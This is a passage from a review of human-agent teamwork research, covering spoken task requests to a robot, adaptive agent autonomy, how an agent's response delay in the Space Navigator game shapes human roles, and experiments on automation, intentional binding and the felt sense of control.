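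Suppose one piece is 30 centimetres from the person's hand and another is 60 centimetres away. Their distance costs are 1 and 0.5, so the robot takes the farther one. If the person asks to place that piece themselves, its cost becomes 0.5 × 100 = 50, and the robot takes the nearer one instead.

In the comparison condition, the system assigned pieces to both the person and the robot. It chose based on the order in which pieces could be placed and their distance from the person's hand, which a camera tracked. Participants had to place the pieces they were given.

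All the participants recognised that their spoken requests had influenced the robot. In the comparison condition, only about a third correctly identified distance and the task's constraints as the basis for the allocation. Most of the others said they couldn't understand the allocation or hadn't paid attention. The published percentages don't match whole numbers of people in a group of 14, so they are only a rough guide. Knowing that your own instructions matter is also easier than working out a hidden distance rule, so the test favoured the spoken-request condition. Participants also rated the robot's choices as clearer and its next action as more predictable when they could make requests.

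Participants felt much less forced to perform particular actions when they could make spoken requests, and 12 of the 14 preferred this condition. Several explained that they had been in control or able to direct the robot. One person preferred the automatic allocation, trusting that the robot was following a strategy even though they didn't understand it. Frustration was lower with spoken requests, and the other workload ratings were similar.

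The language model interpreted every request correctly, but it is unclear how much it added to people's feeling of control, because the comparison condition took away their freedom to choose their own pieces as well as their ability to instruct the robot. A robot that ignored speech but let people pick up whatever they liked might have given them nearly as much feeling of control. The tangram pieces were also easy to describe by colour, shape or position, which is not true of many industrial parts.

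These participants probably disliked automatic allocation, which the Lego builders had preferred, partly because choosing for themselves took less time. The Lego builders spent about five minutes assigning 16 jobs before they could start, whereas the tangram builders could just reach for a piece. In both experiments, people also preferred the arrangement that got the work done sooner. Automatic allocation made the Lego teams faster but slowed the tangram teams, because people had to wait for the robot.

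### An agent that adjusts to the situation

*An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024) describes an agent that varied how much it decided for itself during the work. Fifty people played a computer game in which they and the agent sorted books, filed documents and accepted deliveries. Only the person could pick up the documents and only the agent could reach their labels, so neither could do the whole job alone.

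Four groups worked with an agent whose level of automation stayed the same. Depending on the group, it followed commands only, asked what to do when a problem or a more urgent job came up, suggested an action and waited for approval, or acted and then informed the person. For a fifth group, the agent moved between these levels according to five considerations:

- how confident it was that it could do the job
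- how bad a failure would be
- what the person seemed to be doing and could see
- which of them was better at the job
- whether the person would have to change what they were doing

For example, the agent brought a blue label if it was confident that the person needed one, but if it was unsure about the colour, it asked.

Teams with the adaptive agent had the highest average score, 220 points, compared with 211 for the agent that usually acted by itself and 197 to 206 for the others. With only ten people in each group, these differences could be due to chance. The evidence was clearer that teams accepted more deliveries when the agent was adaptive or highly autonomous, since it could answer the doorbell without waiting for permission. People also rated the adaptive agent as the most intelligent, although only its lead over the agent that just followed commands was statistically reliable.

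Participants responded to only 27% of the questions from the agent that asked for instructions, partly because they were concentrating on their own jobs and missed the messages. They disliked suggestions to change their own task. One was annoyed when the agent asked them to answer the doorbell, because they were already on their way.

The Lego builders had accepted a robot's instructions, but they got their assignments before they started. A suggestion that arrives halfway through a job interrupts a plan the person already has. Changing only what the agent does avoids this interruption. A later experiment, Space Navigator, concerns how long an agent should wait before making that change.

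### Guidelines for teams that are short of time

*Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) offers six guidelines for teams of people and machines in settings such as disaster response and military operations. The guidelines draw on existing research and two workshops, the second with 21 international experts, rather than on a new experiment. Anticipation, adaptive coordination, balancing workload, trust and monitoring came up repeatedly in the workshops.

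| Guideline | What the team should plan for | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Forecasting events and workload, and sharing the information early | Workshops and research on teamwork |
| Adaptive task allocation | Changing the machine's autonomy with urgency and workload | Workshops and an evaluation in a realistic command-and-control setting |
| Prepared routines | Rehearsed team manoeuvres, rules of thumb and training scenarios | Theories of expertise and design proposals |
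| Adaptable information and work | Giving people less information under pressure, and agreeing in advance how roles may change | Workshops and design proposals |
| Trust calibration | Explanations, and prompts to question the machine's output | Workshops and research on explanations |
| Continuous monitoring | Checking performance, teamwork and people's condition | Workshops, reviews and design proposals |

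Of the six guidelines, adaptive task allocation has the most direct experimental support. Neerincx and colleagues cite a 2010 evaluation by De Greef, Arciszewski and Neerincx, which found significant gains in efficiency. The other five also draw on research, including some experiments, but the paper cites no similar test comparing a team that followed the guideline with one that didn't. The guideline on prepared routines relies mostly on the literature, since they were not among the workshops' recurring themes.

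The firefighting experiment, which Neerincx co-wrote, bears on two of the guidelines. Explaining the consequences of a decision changed what people did without measurably changing their trust, so explanations may be useful even when trust ratings stay the same. Adaptive allocation also has a drawback when it sends more decisions to people. Keeping up with the operation, which included coping with time pressure, was the weakest part of participants' control in 26% of cases with the agent that involved them more, compared with 12% with the other agent. A plan that gives people more decisions also has to give them enough time to make them.

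## How long the agent waits: the Space Navigator experiment

When an agent waits before acting on a new task, the person has a chance to act first, so the length of the wait can affect who does what even if nobody assigns the work. Goodman (2016) tested this at the US Air Force Institute of Technology in *Understanding Effects of Autonomous Agent Timing on Human-Agent Teams*, changing only the agent's delay.

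### The game

Participants played Space Navigator, a tablet game that resembles air traffic control. A spaceship appeared at the edge of the screen every two seconds, for a total of 150 in a five-minute game. The player drew a route with a finger from each ship to the planet of the same colour. The team scored points when ships reached their planets or flew through small bonuses, and lost points when ships collided or entered no-fly zones.

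The agent drew a route for any ship that the player had left alone for a set time. It always drew a straight line to the planet, ignoring bonuses, no-fly zones and other ships. Only the player could redraw routes, and could do so at any time, which gave the player final authority at every delay. The delay applied only to the agent's actions, not to the effects of the player's own. Unlike someone waiting for a language model to answer, the player could do the task in the meantime.

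Twenty people aged 21 to 38 practised alone until they played consistently, then with the agent at delays of two and six seconds. In the experiment, they played three games at each of five delays: 0.1, 2.6, 5.6, 8.6 and 11.6 seconds. The order of the delays varied from person to person. They rated their workload after each set of three games.

### From supervisor to operator

Nobody told the participants to supervise the agent or to share the work with it, but their role changed with the delay.

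| Agent delay | Who drew the first route for each ship | What the person mostly did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | The agent, every time | Supervised, redrawing the agent's routes |
| 2.6 seconds | The agent for about 128 ships, or 86% | Supervised, and drew some first routes |
| 5.6 seconds | The person slightly more often than the agent | Worked as a peer, redrawing their own routes about as often as the agent's |
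| 8.6 and 11.6 seconds | The person, almost every time | Did nearly all the work |

At the shortest delay, people had no time to draw a first route, but they redrew up to ten routes a minute to avoid collisions and no-fly zones or pick up bonuses. On average they touched the screen about once every 6 seconds, compared with once every 1.5 seconds at the longest delay. As the delay grew, the agent drew fewer routes, so people redrew fewer of them.

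The average score fell by about 247 points for each extra second of delay up to 8.6 seconds, a total of about 2,100 points, and then levelled off. Workload rose steadily between 0.1 and 5.6 seconds, but Goodman reports workload only on a standardised scale, so the size of the increase is hard to judge.

These results make sense given how fast people can draw. In an earlier experiment with the same game, players without an agent averaged 2.6 seconds between starting a route for one ship and starting a route for the next. A new ship appeared every two seconds, so they fell behind. A slow agent was therefore bound to reduce scores, because it left people with more ships than they could handle.

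### Why the researchers expected this

That earlier experiment, described in *Timing Within Human-Agent Interaction and its Effects on Team Performance*, had surprised Goodman, Miller and colleagues. Because the agent drew such crude routes, they had expected the 36 participants to keep drawing most routes themselves and to leave ships to the agent only when overloaded. The agent's delay was two seconds.

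People drew first routes for about 126 of the 150 ships without the agent, but only 23 with it. With the agent, they redrew 44 routes instead of 22, and the average score rose by 39%, from about 5,800 to 8,040. The agent's straight lines were easy to predict, so people could let it draw the first routes and correct the bad ones.

The researchers used these data to build a simulation of the game in IMPRINT, US Army software that models people's tasks and workload over time. They assumed that people will shed tasks when doing so doesn't hurt their performance. The simulated player repeatedly chose between watching and drawing a route. If the player watched, the agent drew the route once the ship had waited long enough.

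In the earlier data, how often people left a first route to the agent varied with the number of ships on the screen. They drew more routes themselves when there were few ships, probably because they had time, and also when there were many, perhaps because the agent's straight lines were more likely to cause collisions.

Nobody had yet tested other delays, so Goodman and colleagues had to guess how a longer wait would change this choice. They reasoned that people would almost never draw first at 0.1 seconds, and that the agent would almost never do so at 11.6. They drew a straight line between these extremes and used its slope to adjust the probabilities from the earlier experiment:

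probability that the agent draws = probability at a two-second delay − 0.1058 × (delay − 2)

The result can't go below 0 or above 1. In the earlier experiment, the agent drew about 127 of the 150 first routes, so its average probability of drawing one at a two-second delay was 0.85. A delay of 5.6 seconds, for example, lowers this by 0.1058 × 3.6 = 0.38, to 0.47. The agent should then draw about 70 of the 150 first routes and the person about 80. The simulation repeated this calculation as the number of ships changed, and it also predicted that people would draw about half the first routes at this delay.

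At 0.1 seconds, the same sum gives 0.85 + 0.20 = 1.05, which the simulation would cap at 1, so the agent draws everything. At 11.6 seconds, the result is below 0, so the person draws everything.

### How well the simulation did

With a two-second delay, the simulation closely matched the earlier experiment. The average score was 8,053 in the simulation and 8,043 in the experiment, and the agent made 122 routes in the simulation and 127 in the experiment. This was an easy test, because the simulation used data from the same games. The 2016 experiment was a harder test, because it had new people and five delays that nobody had tried.

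Goodman compared the predicted and actual averages across the five delays using R², which is 1 when the points fall exactly on a straight line. It was 0.99 for the person's first routes and 0.985 for the agent's. The slopes are more convincing, because a high R² is not very impressive with only five points that all move in the expected direction. The slopes were 1.05 and 0.92, and exact predictions would give a slope of 1. So the simulation predicted roughly how many routes each side would draw, as well as the direction of the change.

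The fit was weaker for redrawn routes (R² = 0.75) and for the score (R² = 0.78). The simulated scores were too high at every delay, which Goodman attributes to better players in the earlier experiment. The rule for redrawing depended on the number of ships but not on the delay, so he revised it afterwards.

The guess about the delay had a fairly small effect. When Goodman and colleagues made the slope of their line 10% steeper or shallower, the number of routes people drew changed by only two or three on average. The largest change was about ten routes, at a delay of 8.6 seconds.

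### Did the delay decide the roles?

People had little choice at the shortest and longest delays. Nobody could act faster than an agent that stepped in after 0.1 seconds, and waiting 11.6 seconds for help was impractical because five more ships would arrive in that time. At the delays in between, people could choose whether to wait for the agent, and their choices varied.

A minority, only three or four people judging from the averages, preferred to play without the agent. With a delay of 2.6 seconds, they drew an average of 75 first routes and the agent drew 74. For everyone else, the agent drew 139. So at the same delay, the minority shared the work about equally with the agent, while most people acted as supervisors. The minority's results also show that most people could have drawn many more routes at this delay, but let the agent draw them instead. This supports the assumption that people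 hand off tasks when it is safe to.

The people who disliked the agent still got their two highest scores when it waited least, at 0.1 and 2.6 seconds, so an agent can evidently help even people who don't want it.

People also drew 10 to 15 more first routes in the first two sets of games than in the last three. The trend wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that some people took time to learn to rely on the agent.

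"Supervisor" and "peer" describe who drew the routes, which is only part of a role. Goodman points out that decision authority matters too, and the person always made the final decision. A human peer could have objected to a route or redrawn it, but this agent could not.

He didn't ask participants how much control they felt they had, and their workload ratings can't show it. The robot-arm operators who got help reported more control than those who worked alone. Similarly, a player who draws 150 routes without help and falls behind may feel less in control than one who calmly fixes the agent's mistakes.

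The task was also a game with one clear goal, and players lost only points for a collision. In a real control room, people might check a straight-line route more carefully before accepting it, or refuse to wait and see whether the agent would handle an aircraft.

### Using the delay to keep people involved

Goodman and colleagues suggest setting the delay to suit the system's aims. If only the score matters, the agent should act almost at once. If the person must also be ready to catch the agent's errors, a longer delay would let them draw some of the first routes. A designer could then adjust how involved people are by changing only the delay, without moving whole tasks between the person and the agent.

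In the 2016 experiment, lengthening the delay from 2.6 to 5.6 seconds turned most people from supervisors into peers, but it lowered scores by about 3 × 247 = 740 points, roughly 9% of what the earlier group had scored with the two-second agent. By 8.6 seconds, the loss of 2,100 points was nearly as large as the earlier group's whole gain from having an agent, although the two groups were different people.

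It is unclear what the team would get in return. People who do part of the work may notice failures sooner, as they did in the Navy experiments where they got the gauges back for ten minutes, but Goodman didn't test this by making the agent fail unexpectedly. At this pace, people with the fastest agent were busy correcting its routes, unlike Bainbridge's operator, who watches a display on which almost nothing happens. That problem is more likely when ships arrive slowly and the agent needs little correction.

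At a slow pace, involving people might also lower the score less, because they can keep up by themselves. Goodman explored this in the simulation. With a ship every two seconds, the shortest of the three delays he tried gave the best score. With a ship every three seconds, all three delays did about equally well, and with one every four seconds, the longest delay, 8.6 seconds, did best. However, he ran each case only ten times and used probabilities from games with a ship every two seconds.

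Later experiments had mixed results. Harris, in *Variable Timing Effects on Performance and Behavior within Human-Machine Teams*, studied the delay together with the arrival rate and found that the delay did not significantly affect performance, though workload changed. The 247-point figure therefore applies to one version of the game, in which ships arrived faster than people could route them, and designers shouldn't expect the same loss elsewhere.

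### An agent that changes its own delay

If the best delay depends on the pace of the work, the agent could adjust it during the game. Canzonetta and Miller looked for a rule for doing this in *Identifying a Possible Function for Artificial Agent Adaptation* (2019). They had 14 people play short games with nine combinations of delay and arrival rate. People drew more routes per ship when the delay was longer, with a correlation of 0.85 across the averages for the nine combinations.

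The delay had almost no simple correlation with the score or workload. But a straight-line correlation can miss an effect that changes direction, and a fuller analysis found a curved relationship between the delay and the score. The researchers had also left out very long delays at fast arrival rates, where Goodman's players lost the most points.

They then looked for the delay that would give the highest score at each arrival rate, provided that the person drew at least one route for every five ships and workload stayed within a middle range. When ships arrived less than about 1.5 seconds apart, the best delay was zero. As the gap between ships grew, the best delay rose to about 2.5 seconds, stayed there while ships arrived about as fast as a person drew routes, and then rose again. No delay met both conditions when ships arrived more than three seconds apart, so the researchers extended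 the last part of the line.

For a ship every 3.4 seconds, for example, the rule is:

delay = 5.2807 × 3.4 − 11.8955 = 6.1 seconds

In *Assessing Artificial Agent Response Time Effects on Human-Agent Teams*, Canzonetta (2019) compared this variable agent with one that always waited 2.6 seconds. Thirty-two people played a 15-minute game with each agent, while the arrival rate varied among three levels.

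| Time between ships | Variable agent's delay | Result compared with the fixed agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 seconds | 1.1 seconds | Higher score; people drew fewer routes |
| 2.6 seconds | 2.5 seconds | Similar score; people drew more routes |
| 3.4 seconds | 6.1 seconds | Lower score; people drew more routes |

The first and last rows show the trade-off. When ships came quickly, a faster agent raised the score and left people less to do. When they came slowly, a slower agent kept people busier but lowered the score, though the drop was only just statistically significant. That drop goes against the simulation, which had suggested that waiting would have little or no effect on the score when ships came slowly. Across the whole game, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and the two agents' scores didn't differ reliably.

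In the middle row, both agents waited almost the same time, but people drew more routes with the variable one. Canzonetta suggests that the variable agent's slowness in the quiet periods had made people more inclined to act. If so, people respond to an agent's recent behavior as well as its current delay, and a designer can't predict their involvement from that delay alone.

People also rated their workload higher with the variable agent, and 25 of the 32 preferred the fixed one. Thirteen of those 25 called the fixed agent "predictable" or "consistent". A person who knows the agent will act after 2.6 seconds can plan around it. If the delay keeps changing, they have to watch each ship and guess whether to step in. Bailey's participants took on similar extra work when they had to decide when to ask for help.

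Explaining the rule didn't solve this. Canzonetta told half the participants that the variable agent's delay depended on how fast the ships arrived. Twelve of these 16 still preferred the fixed agent, compared with 13 of the 16 who got no explanation. The people who got the explanation also scored lower overall. This may have been chance, since the three best players were in the other group, or the explanation may have given people one more thing to think about.

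Even people who knew the rule had to estimate the arrival rate and work out the delay while playing. As one remedy, Canzonetta proposes changing the display, which did not show how long the agent would wait before drawing a route. A countdown beside each ship, for instance, would let people see whether they had time to act first.

More recent evidence on adaptive automation in general also favours making changes visible. In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) combined studies published between 2000 and 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. People's trust in it was healthier when they could see the changes and quickly override them. Space Navigator's players could override any route, but they had to infer each change in the delay from the agent's behaviour.

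## How much the machine does: an experiment with aircraft conflicts

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) measured felt control, which Goodman did not. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, they varied how much of the work a computer did. Participants rated how much they had caused what happened, and they estimated short intervals so that the researchers could look for intentional binding.

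### Four ways to avoid another aircraft

Thirteen people from ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in controlling aircraft, watched a simulated aircraft follow its flight path across a screen. When another aircraft appeared in the way, the computer circled it in red. Avoiding it took three steps: choosing a new heading, entering it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. A green light and a short sound confirmed the command. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message indicated whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict.

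The computer always detected the conflict, but the number of remaining steps it took over varied.

| Setting | Who chose the heading | Who entered it | Who engaged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Computer chooses | Computer | Person | Person |
| Computer chooses and enters | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

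Each person dealt with nine conflicts at each setting, three for each delay, in random order. After every conflict, they estimated the time between pressing the button and seeing the message, on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. Under full automation they had no button to press, so they estimated the time from the green light instead. After each block of nine, they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (strongly).

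### Longer estimates and lower ratings

With each step the computer took over, people judged the same waits to be longer and rated themselves lower as the cause. Both effects were large, with a partial eta squared (a measure of effect size from 0 to 1) of 0.69 for the estimates and 0.79 for the ratings. Berberian and colleagues interpret the longer estimates as a sign of weaker binding, and so of a weaker feeling of agency.

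The first three settings are the most informative because the person pressed the same button and waited for the same message in each, yet the estimates depended on who had chosen and entered the heading beforehand. Berberian and colleagues conclude that the feeling of control comes partly from selecting and preparing an action and partly from seeing that the result matches the intention. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes an experiment that fits this conclusion, in which people felt most in control when they had many actions to choose from, less when they had a few, and least when they had only one.

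Attention might also explain the difference. People who have just worked out a heading may be wondering whether it will work, and so pay less attention to the passing time. People who have only approved the computer's choice have less to think about. The experiment can't separate this explanation from a change in the feeling of agency.

People's estimates tended to be longer at the settings where their ratings were lower. Berberian and colleagues correlated each person's average estimate at each setting with their rating, and the mean correlation was −0.84. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each person's correlation rests on only four pairs of numbers. For example, if someone's ratings fell from 3 to 2, 1 and 0 while their estimates were 1.20, 1.21, 1.22 and 1.50 seconds, the correlation would be −0.81, even though the estimates barely changed until the last setting.

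People who show more binding don't necessarily feel more in control than others. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* compared binding with scores on a questionnaire about the sense of agency and found no relationship in patients or healthy participants. However, the questionnaire wasn't about a particular task, so it may have been too general to pick up what happened in the experiment.

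### What happened at 750 milliseconds

The automation setting affected the estimates at 1,500 and 2,250 milliseconds but made no reliable difference at 750. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a time window that depends on the task. They compare this to rats learning to avoid a food that made them ill, which they do best when the illness follows a normal digestive delay rather than coming immediately. Similarly, someone steering an aircraft may not expect a result within a second.

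The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results. A simpler one is that automation lengthens people's estimates by a fixed percentage. If that were 10%, it would add 225 milliseconds to estimates of the longest delay but only 75 to estimates of the shortest. An effect that small would be easy to miss with three estimates per person for each combination of delay and setting.

Results from other experiments differ on which delays produce binding. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Common intentional binding effects across diverse sensory modalities in touch-free voluntary actions*, found it at 250 milliseconds but not at 550 or 850. A designer therefore can't use Berberian's result to pick a delay at which automation stops affecting felt control.

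The experiment also doesn't test whether a longer delay lowers people's rating of their control. Participants gave one rating per block, and each block mixed all three delays, so there is no separate rating for each delay. Participants did estimate longer delays as longer, but this only shows that they could tell the delays apart. Other experiments test the effect of delay directly by having people steer a dot that responds late.

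### A little help with the mouse

Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012), in *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, studied a smaller kind of help. Twenty-four people moved a mouse pointer from the centre of a screen to a target of their choice, on the left or right, and clicked it. A beep sounded 150, 400 or 700 milliseconds later, and they estimated the delay.

The computer helped by giving the targets "gravity", which pulled the pointer towards the nearest one. The researchers set the strength of the pull to 0, 3, 6 or 9. At 3 and 6, the computer helped only while the person was moving the mouse. At 9, once the pointer had left the starting area, it kept going to the target even if the person stopped moving the mouse. Each participant did 36 trials at each strength.

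| Help from the computer | Average error in estimating the delay |
|---|---|
| None | −16.8 milliseconds |
| Mild | −16.3 milliseconds |
| Medium | +9.9 milliseconds |
| High | +4.5 milliseconds |

A negative error means people judged the delay to be shorter than it was. Coyle and colleagues had expected binding to weaken gradually as help increased. Instead, mild help made no measurable difference, medium help weakened binding, and high help didn't reliably weaken it further. People's comments suggested that they had noticed even the mild help. The researchers conclude that a computer can give some help without reducing felt control, but that there may be a tipping point beyond which people lose some of it.

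The evidence for a tipping point is weak. The difference between mild and medium help was only 26 milliseconds, and the overall comparison of the four levels was borderline significant (p = 0.05). Participants also did not rate how much control they felt, so the conclusion depends entirely on binding being a good measure of it.

Coyle's results differ from Berberian's, whose measures changed with every step the computer took over. This may be because Coyle's participants always chose the target themselves and the computer only helped them reach it, whereas Berberian's participants lost the choice at the first step. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Berberian's participants felt even less in control when the computer also entered the heading it had chosen.

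Help can even make people feel more in control, as it seemed to for the robot-arm operators. Pagliari and colleagues cite a game with delayed responses in which people felt more in control when the computer ignored their wrong commands than when it carried out every command. So the amount of help may matter less than whether it brings people closer to their goal.

### Telling a computer what to do

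With a voice assistant, a person only gives an instruction, and the computer produces the outcome. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, tested how much agency people feel in this situation. They adapted a 2014 experiment by Pfister and colleagues in which one person, the leader, pressed a button and another, the follower, responded by pressing a second button. Leaders showed binding for the follower's action, but neither person showed binding for the outcome of that action.

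Didion and colleagues replaced the follower with a computer and ran two studies online. The first analysed results from 35 people. A participant pressed a key, which produced a beep. The computer then said "up", "down", "left" or "right" in a synthetic voice, and a square on the screen moved that way. In half the rounds, participants chose a direction with an arrow key, and the computer repeated it. In the other half, they pressed the space bar, and the computer picked a direction at random. In each round they estimated one of the three intervals, each lasting between 200 and 700 milliseconds.

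The researchers saw two problems with this design. The beep came between the instruction and the computer's response, and the square's direction had no consequences for participants. In the second study, with results from 47 people, they removed the beep and turned the task into a game in which a ghost-like character moved left or right and won or lost ten points. Participants who could choose the direction chose the winning one 99% of the time. This time, participants also rated, from 0 to 4, how much they had caused the character to move.

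| Interval | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Keypress to beep | Shorter than expected | No beep |
| Beep to computer's voice | About as expected | No beep |
| Keypress to computer's voice | Not applicable | Shorter than expected, by 42 milliseconds |
| Computer's voice to movement | Longer than expected | Not reliably different from expected |

Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency for the computer's first action but not for the final outcome. Only the second study supports the claim about the first action, since the first study found no binding for the voice. Making the instruction specific made no difference to the estimates in either study.

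People who had chosen the direction mostly judged that they had caused the movement, while those who had pressed the space bar mostly judged that they hadn't, even when the character won points. Pressing the space bar did make the character move, so participants seem to have based their judgments on who had chosen the direction.

According to Didion and colleagues, people judge that they caused an outcome when it is meaningful and their instruction is specific, but the experiments tested only the effect of specificity. Participants gave ratings only in the game, where every movement affected their points, so the experiments have no ratings of meaningless movements for comparison.

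The researchers' analysis of the estimates also limits what they can conclude about the feeling of agency. People's errors depended on the length of the interval, so the researchers fitted a line that predicted the error from the length, then measured how far each estimate was from the line. These differences average zero across all the estimates, so if people judge some intervals to be shorter than the line predicts, they must judge others to be longer. The second study therefore shows that binding was stronger for the computer's voice than for the character's movement, but not that there was no binding for the movement.

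Didion and colleagues recommend that designers encourage people to stop and think about their responsibility when they give a computer instructions, for example by adding a little "friction" to the process. They didn't test whether this works.

### Does binding measure felt control?

All three experiments treat binding as a sign of agency. Critics argue that it comes from something more general, such as seeing two events as cause and effect, or being able to predict when something will happen. They point out that many experiments compare a person pressing a key with a person doing nothing. These situations differ in intention, but also in movement, touch and how predictable the first event is, and any of these can affect how people judge time.

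Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2023), in *No Evidence in Favour of the Existence of 'Intentional' Binding*, tried to separate these factors. In one condition, participants pressed a key themselves. In another, the experimenter pushed the participant's finger down on the key. In the third, participants didn't move, and the first event was a tone or a picture on a screen. In every condition, a cross disappeared shortly before the first event, so participants knew it was coming. The outcome was a tone in the first experiment and a light bulb turning on in the second. Each experiment had 43 participants.

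| Outcome | Own keypress | Finger pushed by experimenter | Outside event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 287 milliseconds | 303 milliseconds | 336 milliseconds |
| Light | 245 milliseconds | 238 milliseconds | 274 milliseconds |

These are average estimates of intervals whose actual average was 450 milliseconds. People judged the interval shorter after their own keypress than after an outside event, which is the usual binding result. But when the experimenter pushed their finger, their estimates were close to those for a voluntary press.

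Kong and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. Values above 3 count as evidence for the effect, values below one third count as evidence against it, and anything in between is inconclusive. For the difference between pressing the key and having the finger pushed, the Bayes factor was 0.82 in the first experiment, which used a tone, and 0.15 in the second, which used a light. The first result is inconclusive, and the second is evidence against an effect of intention. However, the calculation assumed that the effect could be about as large as the biggest in an earlier study, so the second result is stronger evidence against an effect of that size than against one of 10 or 20 milliseconds.

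Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, had participants press a key in both conditions and changed only whether they felt responsible for the result. In one condition, pressing the key made a symbol change colour. In the other, the symbol had already been changing colour, so the change after the keypress looked as if it would have happened anyway. Participants said they felt responsible only in the first condition, yet binding didn't differ between the two. When the researchers made the traditional comparison between pressing a key and not pressing one, they found the usual binding effect.

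### The evidence that intention matters

The case for binding as a measure of agency began with the 2002 finding that binding reversed when a magnetic pulse moved the finger. Moore and Obhi describe a 2003 follow-up in which people prepared to press a key, but a pulse sometimes triggered the same movement first. Binding was much weaker on those trials, even though people had intended to move the finger and it had moved.

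Gutzeit and colleagues object that people can't predict when a pulse will move their finger, and that this unpredictability alone can change how they perceive time. They cite a 2019 experiment in which Kirsch and colleagues made involuntary movements as predictable as voluntary ones and found no difference in binding between the two.

Moore and Obhi's other evidence is harder to explain this way. In one experiment, a tone followed either 80% or 20% of keypresses. When the tone was more likely, people perceived their keypress as happening later, even on trials where no tone came. This didn't happen when a device moved the finger for them.

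The most direct recent support comes from Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*. They repeated a 2019 virtual-reality experiment by Suzuki and colleagues, which had found as much binding when people watched a virtual hand press a button as when they pressed it themselves. Wiesing and Zimmermann ran three versions with 26 people each, and in all three, binding was stronger when people pressed the button themselves. People estimated the interval at 271, 315 and 378 milliseconds after pressing the button, and at 335, 351 and 410 milliseconds after watching the virtual hand.

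The researchers first thought that Suzuki's participants had guessed too close to the middle of the range, which would hide a difference. But changing the order of the intervals didn't measurably reduce this tendency. They now suspect that the older hand-tracking equipment was less precise, but they haven't tested this.

Their experiments show that pressing a button differs from watching someone else press it, but intention may not explain the difference, because the participants who watched also kept their hands still. Kong's comparison tests the role of intention better, since the finger moved in both conditions.

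Recent work hasn't settled the matter. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, another virtual-reality experiment, found no binding and saw the opposite pattern at 400 and 600 milliseconds. Woolford and Suzuki (2026) concluded that binding mainly reflects how well people can predict what they will sense, and that it isn't enough on its own to indicate human-like agency in artificial systems.

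The philosopher Christoph Hoerl and colleagues set out a middle position in 2020. As Gutzeit and colleagues summarise it, binding may come from seeing one event as the cause of another, whether or not the cause is one's own action. Binding could still change with felt control, because people who feel more involved in producing an event may also see a stronger causal link. But a change in binding alone wouldn't show that felt control had changed.

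### What remains if the critics are right

The ratings don't depend on binding. Berberian's participants gave themselves less credit for the manoeuvre with each step the computer took over, and Didion's judged themselves the cause when they had chosen the direction. Both results are fairly unsurprising, because the participants knew who had done what and could report it. The ratings show that people's judgements took account of the division of work, but they don't show how the work felt at the time.

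Coyle's experiment would be weakened the most, since it has no ratings. Its tipping point might still be real, but it would be a change in how people judge time. Even supporters of binding should be careful about treating an underestimate as a sign of agency, because Kong's participants underestimated the gap between two events by more than 100 milliseconds although they had caused neither.

Didion's finding about the final outcome would also be in doubt. In the second study, the interval with more binding started with the participant's own keypress, while the other started with the computer's voice. Kong found a similar difference between keypresses and outside events, even when the finger moved involuntarily. These estimates can't establish that people lack a feeling of agency for what a computer does on their instructions, although that may well be true.

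Berberian's estimates are less open to the critics' objection about comparing a keypress with no keypress, because the person pressed the button in three of the four settings, all except full automation. If binding reflects perceived causation, the results from those three settings suggest that people see a closer link between a command and its result when they have done more of the work behind the command. Differences in attention could also have produced these results.

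Berberian and colleagues hoped that binding could eventually be used to check whether a pilot feels in control of the aircraft. That would require it to work for individuals, not just on average. The conference abstract *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?* reports two sets of data that showed the expected effect on average, but 15 of the 35 people in one and 11 of the 20 in the other had results in the wrong direction for either the action or its outcome. With so much variation, a pilot's interval estimates would be a poor guide to how much control the pilot felt.

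## Late effects: steering a dot that responds after a delay

People can also feel less in control when they make every decision but see the results late. Someone steering a robot over a slow network may tilt the joystick at the right moment and still not feel quite in control of the robot. Berberian's ratings didn't separate short delays from long ones, but other researchers have tested the effect of delay by having people steer a moving dot that responds late.

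### Why a late result feels less like one's own

The most common explanation is the comparator account, which Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, summarise along with its rivals. It has four steps:

1. The person decides to act, and the brain sends a command to the muscles.
2. The brain uses a copy of the command to predict what the person will see, hear and feel.
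3. The actual sights, sounds and touches arrive.
4. The brain compares them with the prediction. If they match, the person feels that they caused the event. The larger the mismatch, the weaker the feeling.

The prediction includes timing, so the expected result at the wrong time counts as a mismatch. Suppose someone presses a key to turn a dot right, and the dot responds 700 milliseconds later. They expect it to turn almost at once, so when it keeps going straight, they press again. The dot then turns twice, more than they wanted, and they can't easily tell which press caused which turn.

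This idea grew out of research on touch. In a 1999 experiment by Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues, people's own movements caused a touch on their skin, and the touch felt more ticklish when it was delayed. As Pagliari and colleagues point out, that experiment didn't directly examine the sense of agency, but many later experiments found that the feeling of control gradually declines as the delay increases.

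Isono and Yanagisawa (2023), in *Predictive Wand*, turned the comparator account into a mathematical model in which felt control falls as surprise rises:

surprise = −ln p

Here p is how probable the result was according to the person's own prediction. The surprise is 0.69 for a result they gave a 50% chance and 3.00 for one they gave a 5% chance. Delay increases surprise partly by making predictions vaguer, because the person has to remember more of their recent commands and more can happen to the object before a command takes effect. With the researchers' simulation settings, the standard deviation of the predicted position grows from about 4.7 pixels at a delay of 200 milliseconds to 9.1 pixels at 800.

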